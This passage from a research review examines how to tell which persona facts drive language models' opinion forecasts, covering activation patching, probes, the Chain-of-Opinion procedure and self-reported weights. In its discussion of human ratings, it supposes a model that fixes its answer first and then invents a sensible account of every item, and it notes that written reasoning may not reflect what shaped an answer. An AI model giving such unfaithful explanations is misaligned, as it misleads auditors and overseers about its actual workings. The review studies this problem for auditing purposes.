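Predicting an opinion doesn't usually seem to require written reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how models reason, including an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which step-by-step prompting helped mainly with maths and symbolic logic. In the test by Do and colleagues, it made almost no difference to ChatGPT's opinion forecasts, although it helped the much smaller Mistral 7B. In many opinion tests, models choose an answer letter directly after the prompt, without writing any reasoning. Because models can often answer this way, we can't assume that the reasoning they do write has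 to name the facts that affected the answer.

But a forecast can depend on the written reasoning even when the model could be as accurate without it. On the logic questions in the 2023 tests, reasoning changed many answers while accuracy stayed almost the same. In the résumé experiment by Macar and colleagues, much of the difference between applicants seemed to arise through the kinds of sentences the model wrote. Opinion forecasts could work in the same way, especially when the profile is long and its facts conflict.

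A researcher could test this on the gun-policy profile by asking for the answer before any reasoning and again after each sentence. If "not too much" has a probability of 0.80 at the start and stays there, the reasoning probably adds little to the forecast. If the probability starts at 0.40 and reaches 0.80 after a sentence about gun programmes, that sentence may have caused the rise. The researcher should then sample other continuations from the point just before that sentence, since the model might have reached 0.80 without it.

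### Activation patching

To see how a fact in the prompt directly influences the answer, researchers have to look inside the network, because editing the text can't show this. The network is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms it at each token separately. Activation patching tests which of these components carry the effect of a particular change to the prompt.

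Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model. Applied to a party line, they would be:

1. Run the prompt with "Party: Republican" and save the activations of every component.
2. Run the same prompt with "Party: Democrat" and record the answer probabilities.
3. Run the Democrat prompt again, but overwrite the activations of one component with the values saved from the Republican prompt.

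If the overwritten component carries information about party that affects the answer, the forecast in the third run should move towards the Republican one. The researcher repeats the third run for each component and compares the results. A common score is

share restored = (patched − Democrat) / (Republican − Democrat)

where each term is the difference between the model's scores for two answers, measured in log odds. In the earlier invented example, the predicted answer had a probability of 0.82 with the Republican line and 0.55 with the Democrat line. Suppose there are only two answers, and that patching one component raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.70. In log odds, this is a rise from 0.20 to 0.85, out of a possible rise to 1.52, so the component restores about half of the difference.

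The result depends on how the researcher changes the prompt, just as it does when the researcher deletes or replaces a persona item. In factual questions about landmarks and people, Zhang and Nanda either replaced the name with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, or added random noise to the network's representation of the name. In GPT-2 XL, an older open model, noise made the most important layers stand out two to five times as strongly as replacement did. They recommend replacement because noise can put the network into a state that ordinary text never produces.

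Written reasoning makes patching harder because the Republican and Democrat prompts may lead to texts of different lengths, in which case the activations no longer line up word for word. The activations line up again if the researcher gives both runs the same reasoning text, but patching then measures only the direct effect of party.

### Where a persona word acts in the network

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, applied the method to personas. They mainly studied Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, and repeated part of the work on larger Llama (3 billion) and Qwen (1.5 billion) models. Each prompt gave the model one of 16 personas, such as "an Asian student" or "a good student", which differed by only one word, and then asked one of about 14,000 MMLU questions. The model answered without written reasoning.

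The personas had small effects. For the ten pairs of personas compared, switching from one to the other changed whether the answer was right on 1% to 4% of the questions. "Good" and "sharp" differed least, as we might expect from two words with similar meanings.

For each pair of personas, Poonia and Jain selected the questions that the model answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with the other. They then patched activations from the correct run into the incorrect one. Across all ten pairs, the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention heads in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. Patching the first MLP only at the position of the persona word worked almost as well as patching it at every position. These early MLPs did not affect the output directly, so their effect must have passed through later layers.

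Poonia and Jain infer that the early MLPs turn the persona word into a richer representation, which attention heads in the middle layers then use. In the smaller Llama model, five heads in layers 9 to 13 consistently gave more attention to racial words such as "Asian" and "African" than to the other persona words. A head in layer 13 focused on colour words such as "White" and "Brown". When Poonia and Jain replaced the early MLP activations from a racial persona with those from a persona such as "good", the heads that had focused on race gave the persona word much less attention. This supports their inference that the middle heads use the output of the early MLPs.

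The evidence about the early layers may not be specific to personas. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 has a large influence on the output whatever the task. If the Llama models are similar, replacing almost any important word might produce a large effect in their early layers. Patching a word unrelated to the persona would help to show whether the effect is specific to personas.

Poonia and Jain also found larger effects when they patched activations from the neutral prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", into the runs for "Asian student" and "White student". They interpret this as removing a bias that hampers the model's reasoning. But they selected only questions that the model got right with the neutral prompt and wrong with the persona. For "White student", there were 300 such questions and 246 with the opposite result. Patching in the opposite direction on those 246 might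 also have seemed to improve the model's reasoning. The neutral prompt also differs from the persona prompts by two words, because it has "assistant" in place of "student", which could explain some of the larger effect.

These experiments are very different from forecasting opinions with a 32-item profile. They used exam questions, where the persona shouldn't affect the correct answer, whereas an opinion forecast should depend on the persona. They also changed one word in a very short description, so they can't show what happens when party, ideology and past opinions overlap.

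### Reading personal attributes from activations

Researchers could also use probes like the one Boppana and colleagues trained to look for facts about the person. They could take many profiles of people whose party is known, delete the party line from each, and train a probe to predict party from the model's activations. If the probe succeeded on new profiles, the activations would contain information about party that came from the other items. This could help explain why deleting the party line barely changes a forecast.

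A successful probe for party wouldn't show that the model uses party in its forecast. The profiles contain clues to party, such as opinions on gun laws, and the activations have to represent those opinions in some form. The probe might combine them into a prediction of party that the model never computes. To test for this, the researcher could train a second predictor on the opinions alone and see whether adding the activations improves its predictions. The researcher would still need to alter the activations that the probe relies on and check whether the forecast changes.

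A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing either. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes trained on the activations of a single token performed near chance, while probes that combined activations from the whole text so far predicted the answer well. Information about a person may be just as spread out across tokens, particularly when it comes from twenty past opinions rather than a line that states the attribute.

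## Asking the model to select the relevant facts and to report their weight

Asking the model is much easier than patching, which requires access to a network's internal values, or deletion tests, which require many runs. A researcher can have the model choose the relevant facts before it makes a forecast, or have it state how much weight it gives to each fact. Do and colleagues built a forecasting procedure around the first idea. A later experiment tested the second by training models to make choices with weights the researchers already knew.

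### The four steps of Chain-of-Opinion

Do and colleagues call their procedure Chain-of-Opinion. It takes five calls to a language model for each forecast:

1. **Filter the declared attributes.** The model reads the person's twelve attributes and the new question, reasons about how each attribute might help, and discards those it considers irrelevant.
2. **Rank the past opinions.** The model receives the person's twenty or so past answers in random order and sorts them by how useful they are for the question.
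3. **Derive values, beliefs and norms.** The model goes through the remaining attributes one by one to infer the person's social and environmental values. It then goes through the top-ranked opinions one by one to infer beliefs and norms, and chooses an answer.
4. **Vote.** The third step runs three times, with the top 8, 10 and 12 opinions, and the most common answer becomes the forecast.

The vote handles cases where GPT-4 refuses to answer. The model declined 3.4% of the questions when it had eight opinions, 1.4% with ten, and none with twelve.

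The third step draws on value–belief–norm theory, which Stern and others published in 1999 to explain environmentally friendly behaviour. In this theory, people's values shape their beliefs, which shape their norms (what they feel they ought to do), which in turn shape what they do. Do and colleagues add a link from demographics to values and apply the chain to subjects far from the environment, such as guns and self-driving cars. The theory is also about people, not language models. A model told to write about values, then beliefs, then norms may do so and still calculate its forecast in some other way.

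### Small gains in accuracy

Do and colleagues tested the procedure on 5,603 OpinionQA answers from 375 people. The basic prompt contained all twelve attributes and the eight past opinions closest in meaning to the question. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Procedure | ChatGPT | ChatGPT-Instruct | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 50.2 | 52.0 | 44.2 |
| Basic prompt, plain step-by-step reasoning | 50.0 | 51.9 | 52.3 |
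| The same, with a vote over several samples | 50.6 | 52.1 | 53.1 |
| Basic prompt, attributes filtered | 50.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |
| Basic prompt, opinions chosen by usefulness | 51.0 | 52.8 | 45.9 |
| Basic prompt, values, beliefs and norms | 51.4 | 52.6 | 53.6 |
| Full Chain-of-Opinion | 52.7 | 53.6 | 54.4 |

The 2% to 4% improvement the paper reports is relative. Compared with the best alternative, the full procedure added 2.1 percentage points for ChatGPT, 1.5 for ChatGPT-Instruct and 1.3 for Mistral. GPT-4's score rose from 58.0% to 59.4%, with ChatGPT doing the filtering and ranking.

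ChatGPT kept an average of 4.79 of the 12 attributes, ChatGPT-Instruct 5.59 and Mistral 8.83. Do and colleagues conclude that more than half of the attributes are noise, but Mistral kept nearly three-quarters of them. Removing seven lines from ChatGPT's prompt raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points. This filtering doesn't protect privacy, because the model has to read all 12 attributes before discarding any. The person's data would stay private only if a separate program filtered it on their own device.

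ChatGPT's ranking of past opinions by usefulness was, on average, almost unrelated to a ranking by similarity of meaning. Do and colleagues compared the two with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of items in the same order, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was about 0 for both versions of ChatGPT and 0.43 for Mistral. In one example about guns, the similarity ranking placed an opinion about how common guns were where the respondent grew up above one about gun safety measures. The model ranked the opinion about safety measures higher and then made a correct forecast.

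Choosing the eight opinions by usefulness instead of similarity improved ChatGPT's accuracy by only 0.8 points, although it must have replaced many of them. Many sets of eight may therefore lead to nearly the same forecasts, as we would expect when opinions overlap.

The model's choice also depended partly on the order in which it read the opinions. For 300 questions, Do and colleagues had the models rank the same opinions five times, presented in a different order each time. They report that top selections of eight or more opinions had at least 60% in common. For eight opinions out of twenty, 60% is about five, whereas random selections would share about three. For twelve out of twenty, random selections would also share 60%.

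Leaving out blocks of facts gives more direct evidence of what helped. With Chain-of-Opinion, ChatGPT's accuracy was 47.8% without any persona facts, 50.1% with only declared attributes, 51.7% with only past opinions, and 52.7% with both. The Shapley values are 1.7 points for the attributes and 3.2 for the opinions. The two blocks overlap, since their combined gain is 1.3 points smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Past opinions also contributed more than declared attributes in the earlier test by Hwang and colleagues.

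### Facts that the model discards and facts that it discusses

Do and colleagues consider their procedure easier to interpret than plain step-by-step reasoning because the model has to account for every item. This is partly true of the filter, because deleting a fact, unlike any written explanation, guarantees that it can't directly affect the final answer. If the model discards the man's citizenship in the first step, for example, the final prompt doesn't contain it.

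But a discarded fact can still affect the answer indirectly. The model sees all twelve attributes when it decides which to keep, so a man's race could affect whether it keeps his religion. The remaining facts may also imply the missing one, as "very conservative" implies a party. This matters because the models discarded citizenship and race most often. Do and colleagues suggest that the models may treat these attributes as sensitive, or that the attributes have little to do with the answers in this dataset. A bias auditor who sees that race is missing from the final prompt should still change the race line in the original profile and run the whole procedure again.

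The item-by-item analysis in the third step is weaker evidence. As with other written reasoning, the model may write a paragraph about a man's church attendance that has no effect on its answer. Telling the model to discuss every item also removes the little information a mention could give about which items influenced the answer. ChatGPT's final prompt contains about thirteen items on average (nearly five attributes and at least eight opinions). If four of them influence the answer and the model discusses all thirteen, it has disclosed every influence. But a reader who picks one of the discussed items at random will find an influence 31% of the time, the same as someone who picks from the prompt at random without reading the reasoning.

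The forecast is a vote over three runs, each with its own reasoning text, but the user sees only one explanation, presumably from the first run that gave the winning answer. The other two runs had different numbers of opinions and may have reached the same answer for other reasons.

Do and colleagues also had three undergraduates rate 100 answers on a scale from 1 to 3. These are the average ratings. GPT-4 has no ratings for the first two steps because ChatGPT carried them out.

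| Model | Filtering | Ranking | Reasonable explanation | Followed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.56 | 2.32 | 2.85 | 2.91 |
| ChatGPT-Instruct | 2.64 | 2.28 | 2.87 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 2.90 | 2.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.31 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 2.16 |

The raters judged whether an explanation made sense and whether the model had discussed the items as instructed. They couldn't judge faithfulness, so a model could settle on its answer first, then invent a sensible account of every item, and still score 3 on both ratings. GPT-4's explanations were rated the most reasonable, but it scored much lower than ChatGPT for following the instructions. The procedure therefore doesn't ensure that the model analyses every item, although Do and colleagues claim it does.

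They also found that the new reasoning format gave more consistent answers than plain step-by-step prompting when ChatGPT answered the same question five times. Consistency is useful in a forecast, but a model whose answers didn't depend on its written reasoning could also give the same answer every time.

The model's written analysis would be easier to test if it had to state how each persona fact affects the answer, for example that weekly church attendance makes "a fair amount" more likely. A researcher could then delete the church line and check whether the probability of "a fair amount" falls. Deleting a fact that the model rates as unimportant should have little effect.

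### Does reasoning improve opinion forecasts?

Plain step-by-step reasoning helped only Mistral in this study. Reasoning about values, beliefs and norms raised the accuracy of the two versions of ChatGPT by 1.2 and 0.7 points over the basic prompt, so the format of the reasoning may matter more than the reasoning itself. Mistral gained only a little more from this format than from plain reasoning. Having the models criticise and revise their own answers lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points.

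A difference of about one point between prompts that ask for reasoning and prompts that don't is hard to interpret, because the prompts also differ in wording. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models' forecasts with answers to a large American election survey and found that the forecasts were severely sensitive to the prompt's wording. They also found grounds to doubt the reasoning behind the models' answers. A fair test would use several wordings of each kind of prompt.

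The models that Do and colleagues used date from 2024 or earlier, before most developers began training models to reason. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, applied this kind of training to opinions. They trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, 6 German parties and 21 American survey respondents. Each model wrote a short rationale and then an answer, and the training rewarded it according to

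reward = 0.25 × format + 0.01 × length + correct

The format score counts up to four correctly placed tags. The length score is 0 if the rationale has the desired number of tokens and falls by 1 for each token over or under that number. The last term is 1 if the answer matches the real one and 0 otherwise. The formula has no term for whether the rationale names what led to the answer.

Berdoz and colleagues first trained the models to imitate written arguments followed by answers, and then added reinforcement learning with this reward. They scored the models by macro-F1, which gives each answer option equal weight. Across three base models and three datasets, reinforcement learning raised the score in eight of nine comparisons, and the average change over all nine was a gain of 3.3 points. The best scores were 71 for the Swiss candidates, where random guessing would score 50, and 45 for the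 American respondents, where it would score 33.

Despite the paper's title, this comparison measures the benefit of reinforcement learning rather than of reasoning, because the models with only the first stage of training also wrote out reasoning. To measure the benefit of reasoning, one would have to train the same models with the same rewards to give only an answer.

Readers can't tell from the rationales which persona items mattered either, because the prompt contained none, only the question and a country. Each model learned its person's opinions through training. For the Swiss and American data, the models first learned to imitate arguments that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had written for both sides of every question. In one example, a model trained on a respondent from the political right agrees that unequal chances in life are not a big problem, and argues that some inequality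 gives people an incentive to work hard. The respondent gave that answer or a similar one in the survey, but the reason came from the models.

Pew Research Center's digital twins, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a low reasoning setting, missed the real survey results by an average of 12 percentage points over nearly 300 questions, Smith reported. According to Suchecki and Florès, Pew found that the twins' answers matched individual people's at similar rates with low, medium and high settings, although the comparison doesn't include a version with no reasoning. More reasoning would also have cost more, and the price of running Opus 4.6 had already led Pew to simulate only 6,700 of the 8,512 people in its January survey.

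In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, GPT-5 did not consistently reproduce the results of 1,500 interviews, even when prompted to reason step by step. Adding information sometimes made the results less accurate. Verasight has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it runs a panel of human respondents, but Pew reached the same conclusion.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared two levels of reasoning effort and found that the amount of reasoning can also affect how a simulated respondent's answers to different questions relate to each other. Scoring each question separately would miss this effect. In an audit of persona facts, influences measured at one reasoning setting may therefore not hold at another.

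### Comparing reported weights with known weights

Instead of reading a model's reasoning, a researcher can ask it for numbers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether such numbers can be accurate. They invented 100 characters and gave each one a type of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos that differed in floor area, ceiling height and three other attributes. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, and the character always chose the option with the higher score:

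score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's values on the five attributes, put on a common scale. A weight of −80 for ceiling height means Macbeth strongly prefers low ceilings.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never included the weights. Afterwards, each model made 50 new choices for every character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In separate sessions, they asked the model to imagine making a choice as the character and to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without stating the choice. They averaged ten reports per character and compared the averages with the regression weights.

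| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The random weights and the weights in the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The model's reports and the weights in its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The original model's reports and the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row rules out the possibility that the trained models merely guessed what most people want in a condo, because the original models could have guessed it too. The trained models also couldn't have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, because they made their choices and reported the weights in separate sessions.

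For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models a second time, using the correct weights for 50 characters as examples of good reports. They tested the models on the other 50 characters, then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, because this training included none of the reports they were tested on. The improvement is also larger than it looks, because the examples contained the original random weights, which the models' choices followed only approximately. A model that reported the random weights perfectly would have scored 0.84 or 0.87, not 1.

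The correlations are weaker evidence about the size of each weight. Suppose a model reported only a direction for each attribute, as +100 or −100, and got it right 81% of the time. If the weights were spread evenly, as the random ones were, that would be enough for a correlation of 0.54. The models' reports may well contain information about size too, but a researcher who wants to know which of two persona items mattered more should check the sizes separately.

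In a third experiment, the researchers found that the second round of training helped the models, at least to some degree, to describe choices for which nobody had given them weights. Of the three experiments, this one is the most similar to opinion prediction, where the model also relies on associations it already had.

Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. A model might instead have learned during training that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and used this both to choose condos and to answer questions about Macbeth. The reports would still be useful to an auditor if they matched the choices.

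### What reported weights could add for personas

For the man in the gun-policy example, one request could produce a weight for each of his 32 persona items, and the researcher could check each weight against deletion tests. A weight of 0 for religion clearly implies that deleting the religion line won't change the answer, while a paragraph about religion may leave this unclear. If the reports proved accurate on a sample of profiles, they could replace some of the many runs that large surveys would otherwise need.

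But the success with trained-in weights may not carry over to facts in a prompt. Macbeth's weights were the same in every choice, and the model had 50 examples to learn them from. A persona item's influence depends on the question and on the rest of the profile, so party may matter a great deal for gun registration and not at all for worry about bills. The model would have to work out that influence for each combination of question and profile.

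The condo scores were also simple sums by design, so changing one attribute had the same effect on the score whatever the others were. Party and ideology overlap, so the effect of one can depend on whether the other is present. "How much weight did you give to party?" then has no single correct answer, even for a model that could report its own workings perfectly. The researcher would have to ask something as exact as how much the probability of "not too much" would fall if only the party line were missing.

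Another difficulty is that guessing works much better for opinions than it did for the condos. Plunkett and colleagues used random weights so that common sense would be useless. But anyone who follows American politics can guess that party matters more than marital status for forecasting someone's opinion on gun laws, and a language model can make the same guess without knowing anything about its own workings. Its reported weights might then correlate well with the measured effects but be wrong in the cases an auditor cares about, where an item such as ethnicity affects the answer unexpectedly.

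If the model reports weights in the same session as its forecast, it can adjust one to fit the other. Asking about an item may also increase that item's influence, as Mehta's results for exam hints suggest. A separate session avoids both problems, but the report can then describe only how the model tends to use the profile, not the chain of thought that led to a particular forecast.

Researchers could test reported weights for personas by adapting the second experiment. They would first measure each item's effect by deleting it, for a few hundred profiles, then train the model on the measured effects for half of the profiles and test its reports on the other half. They should compare the reports with guesses by a different model that has read the same profiles, and with each item's average effect in the training half. If the model's reports are no more accurate than those averages, it has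 learned only that party usually matters. To be useful in an audit, the reports would have to be accurate for profiles where party didn't matter but another item did.
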